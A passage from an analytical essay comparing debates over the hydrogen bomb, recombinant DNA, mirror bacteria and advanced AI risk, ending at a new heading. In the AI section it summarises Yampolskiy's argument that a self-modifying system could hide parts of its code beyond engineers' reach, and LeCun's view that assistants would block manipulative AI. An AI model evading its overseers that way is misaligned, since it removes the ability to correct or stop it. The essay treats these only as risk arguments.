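Fear of the Soviet Union explains the government's decision better than any change in the technical outlook. On 21 October 1949, eight days before the committee met, Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that the super was technically not very different from what it had been more than seven years earlier, but that "the climate of opinion" had changed. Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence had been promoting the bomb, and members of Congress had seized on it as the answer to the Soviet test. Oppenheimer added that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work, but that this was not his main concern. His letter, also in Polenberg, is stronger evidence than his testimony because he wrote it before he had to defend himself.

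Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes another witness at the hearings, on the other side of the debate, who testified that he had dreaded waking up one day to pictures of a hydrogen explosion off the coast of Siberia.

The Korean War began almost five months after Truman's order, so it cannot have been the cause. But the war made it easier to spend money on weapons and harder to argue for restraint while the calculations were going badly.

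| Period | Technical outlook for the super | Political events | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1949 | Much as before, with better than even odds | Soviet atomic test in August | Advisers and three of five commissioners oppose an all-out programme |
| January 1950 | No new design | Pressure from Congress and fear of a Soviet super | Truman orders work to go ahead |
| Rest of 1950 | Worse, as calculations undermine the design | Korean War begins in June | Work continues |
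| 1951 | Much better, with the Teller–Ulam design | War continues | Leading doubters support development |

Technical estimates did not control policy in 1950. They gave the government reason to hold back in January and to become more cautious over the rest of the year, but it went ahead with the hydrogen bomb and kept going. The political explanation fits 1951 less well, because leading scientists changed their minds about the programme that year without any new shock comparable to the Soviet test. The Soviet threat therefore probably explains why the government started, while the new design probably explains why so many scientists stopped objecting.

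Oppenheimer testified that his committee never again raised the moral and political issues in its reports on the hydrogen bomb programme after Truman's decision to pursue it. The members had therefore stopped opposing the programme officially a year before the successful design appeared in 1951, perhaps because they saw their job as advising on a policy the president had already chosen. The design may have saved the programme. Oppenheimer thought that without it the United States would probably still have had no hydrogen bomb in 1954. A few more years of failure might have revived the case for an agreement with Moscow.

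The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's overruled advice had been basically correct. His judgement concerns whether restraint would have been safe and leaves open whether it could have lasted.

Historians cannot use the atomic bomb to determine how a working design alone affects policy, because the Americans and British feared a German bomb throughout the years in which they decided to build their own. Historians would need a case in which a working design appeared and no government feared that a rival would build it first.

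## Restricting biological research before the danger is established

Recombinant DNA comes close to being a case of research restricted before its danger was established. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could cut DNA from different sources, join the pieces and multiply the result in bacteria. The method was cheap, and no government was openly racing another to use it. Although the technique had not hurt anyone, some of the scientists who knew most about it then asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and their colleagues agreed.

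In December 2024 another group of biologists asked for a restriction on mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Both groups acted on hazard claims they could not prove. The recombinant DNA researchers could soon test theirs in mice, but fully testing the hazard of a mirror bacterium would require making one.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

The worry began when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

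In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss them. One kind would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The signatories admitted that they were judging potential dangers, because hardly any data existed.

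About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They ended the pause for most experiments, on condition that precautions increased with the estimated risk. They recommended sealed rooms, filtered air and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained forbidden. ORF Middle East says Asilomar influenced both the NIH rules and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide.

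Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH then carried out one of the feared experiments. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily but does not seem to infect people. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and later checked the animals' blood for antibodies, a sign of infection.

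Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice by either route. The viral DNA could still cause infection once the researchers had cut it free of the bacterial DNA. Some preparations with two copies joined end to end infected mice by injection, though much less efficiently than the virus itself. Rowe and Martin's team published these results in March 1979 and took them as evidence that putting a virus's DNA into bacteria made it less dangerous than the virus that laboratories already handled. Critics replied that the injections had shown a new way of causing an infection, and that one virus in weakened bacteria could not represent every possible combination.

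The critics' objection about generality was reasonable, but the test was demanding, because polyoma is so infectious in mice that even a small leak should have shown up. The test also changed policy less than is commonly thought. The NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, before the papers appeared, partly because infectious-disease specialists had concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. After further revisions in the early 1980s, most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

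The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Critics, including the historian Susan Wright, argue that the organisers confined the discussion to hazards they could handle. Molecular biologists could prevent accidents with better laboratories and weakened bacteria, but a government that wanted a weapon would have no use for a weakened strain. The Soviet Union was starting a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering at about that time. The organisers had only a few days, and a wider agenda might have produced no agreement. Their rules dealt with accidents, and later experiments supported relaxing them, but neither addressed deliberate misuse.

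### Molecular handedness

Many molecules, which chemists call chiral, come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that the amino acids in natural proteins are almost exclusively left-handed, while the sugars in natural life, including those in DNA, are right-handed. Enzymes, which speed up most of the chemical reactions in a cell, are chiral too. Just as a left glove does not fit a right hand, an enzyme that cuts a natural protein will usually fail to bind to that protein's mirror image.

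Chemists already make mirror molecules. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*, cellular enzymes quickly degrade natural molecules but not their mirror versions, so researchers are exploring mirror peptides (short chains of amino acids) as drugs that would last longer in the body.

A mirror bacterium would have every chiral part reversed. Given food that was mirror-image or achiral (identical to its mirror image), it would live just as its natural counterpart does, because for practical purposes chemistry works equally well in both mirror forms. The existence of natural bacteria therefore proves that a mirror bacterium could function, but not that anyone can build one or that it could thrive where most of the food has the wrong handedness.

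### Why natural defences might fail

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues started the current debate with their 2024 *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, which described two kinds of protection that mirror bacteria might escape.

Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and in healthy animals the immune system clears them. It must first recognise them, and many of its receptors recognise chiral shapes, which differ from their mirror images. In people and other vertebrates, some cells also cut foreign proteins into pieces and display the pieces to other cells, which helps start antibody production. Experiments show that mirror-image proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies.

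James Smith, one of the 38 authors, pointed out at a 2025 workshop that patients who lack just one important immune pathway often die young, and that a mirror bacterium might weaken several at once (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). Plants may have a similar weakness. Jonathan Jones, another author, expects mirror bacteria to be "invisible to plants' immune receptors" (The Sainsbury Laboratory, *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*).

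The other protection comes from the organisms that kill bacteria outdoors. Viruses called phages attach to the surfaces of bacteria and use their machinery to multiply, and neither step should work on mirror bacteria. Single-celled predators might fail to recognise or digest them, and most antibiotics made by rival microbes would not work on them. Adamala and colleagues feared that mirror bacteria could therefore spread like an invasive species with few predators and repeatedly expose people, animals and crops to infection.

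"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 article in Science, concluded that lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, could not be ruled out, and called its analysis "necessarily uncertain". Others have since made the warning sound more definite. SBS reported that the board that sets the Doomsday Clock described the scientists as having warned of a "potentially existential threat to all life on Earth", although the article covers many species but not all life.

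### What nobody can build yet

The most detailed account of the obstacles comes from Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes some of the largest mirror molecules in existence. In a commentary for *Nature*, Zhu (2025) reported that the group had taken nearly four years to chemically synthesise a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. The group had also been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, and was still years from succeeding. Even that ribosome would make only short peptides and small proteins.

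A living bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, many of which nobody has fully described yet. Researchers would have to make each one in mirror form, fold it correctly and put it in the right place at the right time. Nobody has assembled a self-replicating cell even with natural parts taken from living bacteria. Zhu concluded that a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science".

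Adamala and colleagues agreed that the project would be harder than any feat of biological engineering so far, and put it at least a decade away. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. These estimates do not contradict Zhu, who gave no date. Neither side argues that the organism is physically impossible, and both think it is currently out of reach. They disagree about what to restrict in the meantime.

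### Scientists who changed their minds

A few years before the warning, many of the same researchers had been enthusiastic about making mirror cells. The biologist John Glass recalled that people proposed the idea at a US National Science Foundation workshop on synthetic cells. Of the 80 or 90 specialists present, "not one of us thought this was a bad idea", he said, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth. How Do We Stop Them?*. The foundation funded several groups to begin the work. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Chinese and German public funders also paid for mirror biology projects.

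Kate Adamala, the first author of the *Science* article, had worked towards a mirror cell, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Adamala and colleagues wrote that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, but they became worried after examining the question in detail. Their group included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists, biosecurity specialists and people who build cells.

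People who build synthetic cells are experts on whether and how someone could make a mirror cell, but the danger depends largely on immunology and ecology. The eighty specialists in the earlier group had the same gap in their knowledge of those fields, so their unanimity is weaker evidence about the hazard than eighty independent opinions would be. The later group covered more of the relevant fields, but it formed around the question of risk, so it may have attracted people more inclined to worry.

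### What the warning asked for

The article came with a 299-page technical report containing the full analysis. Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They wanted rules against research that aimed to create mirror bacteria, and wanted funders to refuse to pay for it. They also proposed preventing the production of a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and asked governments to consider monitoring sales of certain mirror ingredients.

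They wanted no new restrictions on research on mirror molecules, including mirror drugs, and thought that most work on synthetic cells with natural chirality should continue. In their view, scientists could also study how immune systems react to mirror molecules and develop ways to detect mirror bacteria, as long as they made neither the bacteria nor the key precursors.

This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that mirror life is safe. Smalley also put the burden on the other side when he treated Drexler's lack of a working strategy as a sign that assemblers could not work. But he was drawing a conclusion about what is physically possible, while the biologists were deciding what to do under uncertainty, which requires weighing the consequences of each possible mistake. They argued that the benefits of mirror bacteria are small because chemists can make mirror molecules in other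 ways, and WHO also judged the benefits to be small. If they are right, wrongly banning a harmless mirror bacterium would sacrifice little, while wrongly permitting a dangerous one could do enormous harm.

The weakness is that the article did not specify what evidence would count as "compelling". No finite experiment can prove that something is totally harmless, as Weinberg pointed out about radiation, so a strict reader could reject any evidence.

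### The sceptics' case

Sceptics of the hazard claim first argue that a mirror bacterium could use most nutrients in nature badly or not at all, because those nutrients come from living things and have natural handedness. Researchers can estimate this handicap by feeding mirror nutrients to natural bacteria, since by symmetry a natural cell with mirror food should grow about as well as a mirror cell with natural food. One presenter at the National Academies workshop used this method. The slides, published by the National Academies, report an extreme growth defect in one species and "a huge growth defect" in general. They also note that few studies have measured the relative advantage of natural cells.

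An infected animal might be an even worse source of food for mirror microbes. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* points out that hosts bind iron, zinc and other trace nutrients in chiral complexes, and a mirror microbe would struggle to extract them. It suggests that such microbes would at most live harmlessly in the body.

The workshop slides also dispute the claimed escape from predators. Many single-celled predators eat indiscriminately. Some sweep water into an oral funnel and swallow whatever particles arrive, apparently regardless of handedness. Bacterial cell walls contain both left- and right-handed amino acids, and the predators' enzymes can already handle both. The slides quote the technical report's admission that nobody has worked out in detail how any species of these predators tracks and kills prey.

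Some immune defences also depend little on handedness. Many animals and plants make small peptides that kill bacteria mainly through their positive electric charge. Some antibodies recognise an unusually wide range of shapes and might bind to mirror molecules by chance. Zhu adds that the sugar chains on a bacterium's surface are less uniform in handedness than its proteins or DNA, so the immune system might react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to isolated mirror proteins. Ratmir Derda and other scientists had raised this possibility in a letter responding to the *Science* article.

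Finally, natural pathogens cause disease partly by using specialised molecules that fit their hosts, and mirror versions of those molecules would not fit. The presenter concluded that mirror versions of some hospital infections were conceivable but might not be catastrophic, and that the chance of catastrophe was "likely much lower than has been argued".

Adamala and colleagues had anticipated the argument that a mirror bacterium would lack the specialised molecules needed to infect a host. They replied that bacteria need such molecules mainly to overcome the host's immune defences. If the immune response largely failed, ordinary growth inside the body might be enough to kill. The argument about specialised molecules therefore depends on how well the immune system would respond to a mirror bacterium. Most of the evidence on that question concerns single molecules, because no mirror cell exists.

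### Competition for food

In 2026 Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, tried to settle the ecological question with mathematical models. In the models, a few mirror cells enter a community of natural ones. When natural cells die, they release achiral nutrients, which mirror cells can use fully, and nutrients with natural handedness, which mirror cells use poorly.

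In one version, the whole community recycles its nutrients. If the two kinds of cell turn usable food into growth equally well, the mirror cells can spread only when

d_m < d_n × [a + u(1 − a)]

where d_m and d_n are the death rates of mirror and natural cells, a is the share of recycled nutrients that is achiral, and u measures how well mirror cells use natural-handed food compared with natural cells. The bracket is less than 1 whenever mirror cells have a handicap, so they must die more slowly than their competitors to succeed.

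The models use illustrative values, such as a = 0.1 and u = 0.5. The bracket is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so mirror cells could invade only if their death rate was below 55 per cent of the natural one. If they could not use natural-handed food at all, u would be zero and the threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

Pla-Mauri and colleagues also modelled many species sharing food that flows in from outside. In this model, a mirror cell that differs from a natural competitor only in handedness always loses. Both cells use achiral food equally well, but the natural cell does better on the other available food. The mirror cell's preferred food hardly exists, because natural life does not make it.

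The original abstract of *Ecological constraints to mirror life* called widespread establishment of mirror organisms "highly unlikely". By the end of June, the abstract had dropped that conclusion and said only that mirror life "might face severe limitations". Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reported that the modelling suggested natural cells would outcompete mirror ones in the wild.

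### The reply about death rates

Six scientists, most of whom had signed the *Science* article, replied in July. Their *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026) accepted the mathematics but disputed the conclusion. Many of the models in the original paper's main text gave mirror and natural cells the same death rate, which guaranteed that the worse-fed competitor would lose. But the warning had been about mirror cells that escape the things that kill natural ones.

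Mirror cells could invade in the models with a predator that ate only natural cells. Pla-Mauri and colleagues treated this as a special case that applied mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues replied that viruses, predators and rival microbes often cause most bacterial deaths in surface waters, living soils and other places rich in food. They also noted that the supplement to the original paper contained further models in which invasion was plausible, and that the paper's main text barely mentioned them.

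Suppose that a fraction f of natural bacteria's deaths comes from attackers that mirror cells would escape entirely, and that everything else kills both kinds equally. The mirror death rate is then (1 − f) times the natural one. With the illustrative values in the formula, mirror cells could invade if f was more than 45 per cent, or more than 90 per cent if they could not use natural-handed food at all. Ecologists can measure how many bacteria die from viruses and predators in a given place, but they do not know how many of those attackers would also kill mirror cells.

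On the present evidence, Agashe and colleagues have the stronger case. The models give good reason to think that mirror bacteria would fail in some places, but not that they would fail everywhere. The reply does not establish that they would succeed, because it relies heavily on the expectation that mirror cells would escape most predators, which is disputed in the workshop slides.

Pla-Mauri and colleagues also argued that nobody has found organisms with an alternative biochemistry living alongside ordinary life. This is weak evidence that such organisms would fail, because they may never have arisen. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

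### Whether a moratorium is premature

A person can accept that mirror bacteria might be dangerous and still think restrictions have come too early. Zhu supports a ban on creating organisms or molecules that could endanger health or the environment, but objects to halting basic research over such a distant possibility. He wrote that it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before cities were electrified. He also argued that if such a remote possibility justified a moratorium, much of chemistry, physics and computer science would need one too.

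He also thinks broad limits would sacrifice real benefits. Dozens of mirror peptides and pieces of mirror DNA or RNA are in development as drugs. Mirror enzymes might break down plastic for longer than natural ones, and mirror DNA could store information without decaying as quickly. A mirror ribosome would probably speed up drug discovery. The biochemist Sven Klussmann, who founded a pharmaceutical company, agreed that the risks deserved thought but said "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

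The electricity analogy is weak, because engineers could test alternating current in one building and switch it off. The *Science* article also does not propose the general halt that Zhu argues against, since it exempts mirror drugs and most other research on mirror molecules. The two sides disagree about work that is useful in itself but would also bring a mirror cell closer, especially building a mirror ribosome. WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should build one. Zhu's group is trying to, so he has unusual expertise but would also lose out if the work were restricted.

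Instead of a ban, Zhu proposed a checkpoint. Governments could wait until somebody assembles a self-replicating cell from natural parts, and then write rules, because making a mirror version would be much harder and would leave them time. The advantage is that the rules would rest on better knowledge. The difficulty is that nobody can be sure how much time would remain. Work on mirror components would have continued in the meantime, and governments might take years to agree. (How to design rules that respond to such signs is a subject for a later section.)

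A vague restriction can also do damage. The *Science* article recommended forbidding research "with the goal of creating mirror bacteria". *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that people could stretch this to cover anything that might someday help build them, which in the extreme case would include all biochemistry. The essay, two of whose authors signed the warning, asks for a clear stopping point like the one in human gene editing, where doctors may alter cells in a living patient but may not make changes that the patient's children would inherit.

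The law professor Alta Charo gave the workshop examples of poorly drafted bans. In the 1970s, early American bans on fetal tissue research often defined a fetus so broadly that they also covered embryos. Some bans on human cloning in the 1990s also covered ordinary laboratory work. Charo warned that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is "a veiled call for prohibition". By this standard the 1974 letter proposed a real pause, since it named particular experiments and a meeting to reconsider them. The recommendation on mirror life has no such date or test, but it is openly a call for prohibition unless the evidence changes.

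Officials can also overreact to a new technology before they understand it. In 2016, a US government threat assessment listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction. Later assessments listed it only as a technology to watch, and eventually stopped mentioning it.

Decision points work best on people who intend to obey them. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that the proposal for them pays too little attention to people who would deliberately make and release a mirror organism. Asilomar had the same gap, but it matters more for mirror life because, according to Adamala and colleagues, once someone had built a mirror bacterium with safeguards, others could remove them fairly easily. In their view, the best protection against a malicious builder is to keep anyone from learning how to build a mirror bacterium.

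### What governments and institutions have done

Nearly all the action so far has been advice or funding decisions. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have confirmed they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror life, or have told grantees to avoid enabling it. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The UK Government Office for Science held a round table on the subject in January 2025. A month later, participants in a meeting marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed an appeal against creating mirror life.

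In July 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee released a draft report that recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Charo observed that no mechanism exists to enforce it. She also suggested that conditions on funding are one of the main tools available in the United States, and that they become less effective as federal funding shrinks. American states can act without the federal government, and in the 1970s some states and cities regulated recombinant DNA research before it did.

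The National Academies held the workshop that September, with 26 presentations. It was funded by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that several people who co-wrote the *Science* article advise. Some participants saw mirror molecules as beneficial and low in risk, but others emphasised how little evidence there was about self-replicating mirror cells. One suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, while another thought it premature to identify measures for reducing risk. The proceedings record individual views rather than a consensus, so neither side can claim the National Academies' support.

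The discussion also covered how to weigh risks against benefits. Michael Imperiale, who had advised the US government on experiments that made bird flu more transmissible, proposed asking whether an experiment would clearly help humanity, whether a safer one could answer the same question, and whether a laboratory could do it securely. He wanted this review to happen before the experiment, not when the researchers tried to publish. Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that such a framework is insufficient if the risk is "credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify a clearly catastrophic risk. This does not resolve cases where some experts find the catastrophe credible and others find it far-fetched.

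Some policy specialists see the present uncertainty as an opportunity. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, recalled that six countries agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy in January 1946, too late to prevent the weapon. No government has any mirror life to give up. The comparison is fair on timing, and mirror bacteria seem to offer less military advantage than a bomb because they might kill the attacker's own people and crops. An international working group described by the Carnegie Endowment is preparing recommendations on where to set limits.

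Official warnings became stronger in 2026. In February WHO judged that mirror life "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm" and recommended its existing framework for overseeing risky biology. In its brief *Mirror Life*, published on 9 March, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board argued that international guardrails should come well before anyone can create a mirror organism. At a later panel, Gérard Escher of the Geneva foundation GESDA, a member of the board's network, preferred a few narrow red lines to sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

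These warnings are not all independent evidence, because WHO's document closely follows the *Science* article, including its estimate of at least a decade and its list of benefits. If the technical report had contained a serious mistake about predators, WHO would probably have repeated it. The warnings do show that experts outside the original group found the analysis credible, and they make it easier for a government to act.

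### When the test would create the danger

The NIH team's polyoma experiment also required making what people feared, bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus. It was safe because the researchers could limit the danger by using a virus that infects mice instead of people, putting its DNA into crippled bacteria, and trying one combination before moving on to the next. Even if containment had failed, the likely result would have been some infected mice.

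Researchers have no safe stand-in for testing how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. A feeble strain might be harmless, but it would not show how a hardier one behaves, and making it would teach people most of what they need to make the hardier one. Adamala and colleagues also doubted that biological containment would be reliable, because bacteria that depend on a chemical absent from nature can lose that dependence through evolution or human error. Releasing mirror bacteria into soil would test the ecological claims directly, but the release might be irreversible.

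Scientists can still test parts of the hazard claim without making a mirror cell.

| Disputed question | Test without a mirror bacterium | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Could mirror bacteria find enough food? | Grow natural bacteria on mirror nutrients | Competition outdoors, and later evolution |
| Would the immune system respond? | Expose animals or lab-grown tissue to selected mirror molecules | The response to a whole, multiplying cell |
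| Would predators eat them? | Study how natural predators find and digest prey | Whether they could live on mirror prey |
| How much would escaping predators help? | Measure what kills natural bacteria in water and soil | How many of those killers would also attack mirror cells |

These partial tests are useful because a worldwide invasion requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose an official estimates a 0.6 chance that mirror bacteria would evade immunity, a 0.5 chance that they would then find enough food outdoors, and a 0.5 chance that they would also escape enough predators. The chance of all three is 0.15. If feeding experiments lowered the second estimate to 0.05, the combined chance would fall to 0.015. If they raised it to 1, the combined chance would only double, to 0.30.

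Partial tests can therefore provide considerable reassurance, though they cannot confirm the full danger. Sceptics ought to welcome them, since reassuring results on food or predators are the most plausible way to meet the demand for compelling evidence. The calculation applies only to the worldwide scenario. Adamala and colleagues thought that a mirror bacterium with fewer hosts and habitats could still do unprecedented harm, so that risk would remain even if global spread were ruled out.

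James Wagstaff, a speaker at the workshop, called for a research agenda to narrow experts' disagreement about the risk. If scientists agreed before doing the experiments which results would be enough to relax or tighten the restrictions, neither side could easily raise its standard of proof afterwards. Mirror drug research can continue in the meantime, and so far the restriction has mainly affected the few groups that wanted to make a mirror cell.

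## What tests and forecasts have done to the argument over advanced AI

The dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence has had far more new evidence than the disputes over assemblers and mirror life. AI companies release new systems every few months, and outsiders can measure what those systems do, whereas nobody can fully test a mirror bacterium without making one. Most of the new evidence in 2025 and 2026 went against people who expected slow progress, but it did much less to settle whether superintelligence would cause a catastrophe.

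### What sceptics of AI catastrophe believe

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe may believe that machines cannot think as people do, that current methods will not produce AGI, that AGI will take decades and spread slowly, or that AGI may come soon but will not be catastrophic.

The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn developed the case against thinking machines in the 1980s. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe its strongest form, which holds that intelligence comes only from biological evolution and can never be engineered into a machine. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a book about the AI industry, suggests asking instead what AI can do and how quickly that is changing. This is the better question for an argument about catastrophe, because a machine that can design a weapon is dangerous whether or not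 it understands what it is doing.

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport doubts current AI methods. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he imagines someone lecturing bioethicists on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first ask why the speaker expected anyone to clone one. Newport complains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, gave a long interview about the danger without explaining how anyone would build a superintelligence. His objection is close to Nordmann's complaint about "if and then" reasoning, and it puts the burden of proof on the people giving the warning.

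In the comments, a safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about today's language models asked whether Newport thought superintelligence was impossible, more than 20 years away, or possible within 20 years but not worth discussing. He argued that it is possible because human brains already run on some set of algorithms that faster chips could run too. Another commenter answered that mind reading should also be possible in principle, because the brain is physical, yet nobody is close to it. Both are right, because the brain, like the ribosome in the assembler debate, is good evidence of physical possibility but weak evidence that engineers can copy it.

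In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt them. They expected AI's effects on the economy to take decades because adoption is slow when organisations have to change their habits and rules. This view is compatible with rapid progress in the laboratory.

Yann LeCun's position, that people can manage the dangers as they arise, is mostly about harm.

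### Curves that look alike at the start

Fisher and Severini ask why people disagree about whether AI will transform society, leaving aside whether it will be good or bad. "Transformationalists" expect it to. Some, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, call the change inevitable, while others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call it likely. Some sceptics make long-range forecasts with different curves, and others refuse to look far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimates to ten years.

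According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in this debate has to assume answers to three questions that are not open to scientific proof. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly forecast? Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stall?

Long-range forecasters on both sides have made bad mistakes. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

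Kurzweil and Modis have argued for years about whether progress follows an exponential curve or an S-curve, which starts the same way and then flattens. In the standard S-curve, something of size N with a ceiling of K grows at the rate

growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

where r is the rate it would have with no ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 per cent slower than on the exponential curve, a difference that would disappear in any real data. At half the ceiling it is 50 per cent slower. The early record therefore can't show which curve a technology is on, and Kurzweil has said that he and Modis disagree only about when the levelling off will come.

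The question about innovation is more open to evidence than Fisher and Severini allow. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If progress equals research effort multiplied by research productivity, effort has to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year to keep progress steady. AI might add effort faster than that, and researchers can try to measure whether it does.

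Fisher and Severini also say that the transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. This is a good objection to anyone who calls AGI inevitable, but a weaker one to someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent, which may be enough to justify a precaution.

### How LeCun and Yampolskiy reach their conclusions

Koçak and colleagues broke opinions from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, including some that the speakers left unstated. One of LeCun's arguments rests on the premise that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that it will block the attempt as a spam filter blocks junk mail. It also relies on the premises that countermeasures have followed breakthroughs throughout history, and that advances in AI will spread through the industry too quickly for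 anyone to keep a decisive lead. LeCun concludes that people can handle the catastrophic risks by developing AI gradually.

Roman Yampolskiy considers AI systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. He argues that to guarantee their safety, engineers would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has done with any complex program. A system that can rewrite itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, out of the engineers' reach. Because an existential failure allows no second attempt, he compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine.

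LeCun's historical premise is weak here because the record of countermeasures comes from dangers that people survived. Yampolskiy argues only that nobody can guarantee safety, which leaves the size of the risk open. If the chance of an unrecoverable failure is q each year, the chance of getting through a century is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. That is about 90 per cent when q is one in 1,000 and about 37 per cent when q is one in 100. A government would treat these two risks very differently, even though safety is not guaranteed in either case.

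Claims about causes made up 40 per cent of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk, forecasts 26 per cent, and present facts only 19 per cent, although present facts made up 39 per cent of the premises. Tests of existing AI systems mostly supply present facts. They can change a forecast, but they seldom show directly whether, for example, many friendly AI assistants would stop a hostile one.

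### A survey that both sides claimed

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that most experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He was answering Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which had used surveys of researchers to estimate when human-level AI might arrive.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports surveys from 2012 and 2013, in which 170 of the 549 people invited replied. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31 per cent. The average was 36 per cent among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 21 per cent among the 29 who answered from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

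Etzioni's survey had one question, which was when "we will achieve Superintelligence". It went to 193 fellows of the main American AI association, and 80 answered. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results as percentages, which work out like this:

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 54 |
| Never | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of the experts he surveyed saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that the same figures could have supported a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts thought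 superintelligence inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about harm from an answer about timing. But their own evidence was rather thin. They wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome, but only 29 had responded, so that could be as few as 15 people.

The two sides were also closer than the headlines suggested. Inverse reported that Etzioni considered malevolent AI a reasonable subject when looking 50 or 100 years ahead, and Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. They disagreed mainly about how urgent the work was.

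### Scores on two hard tests

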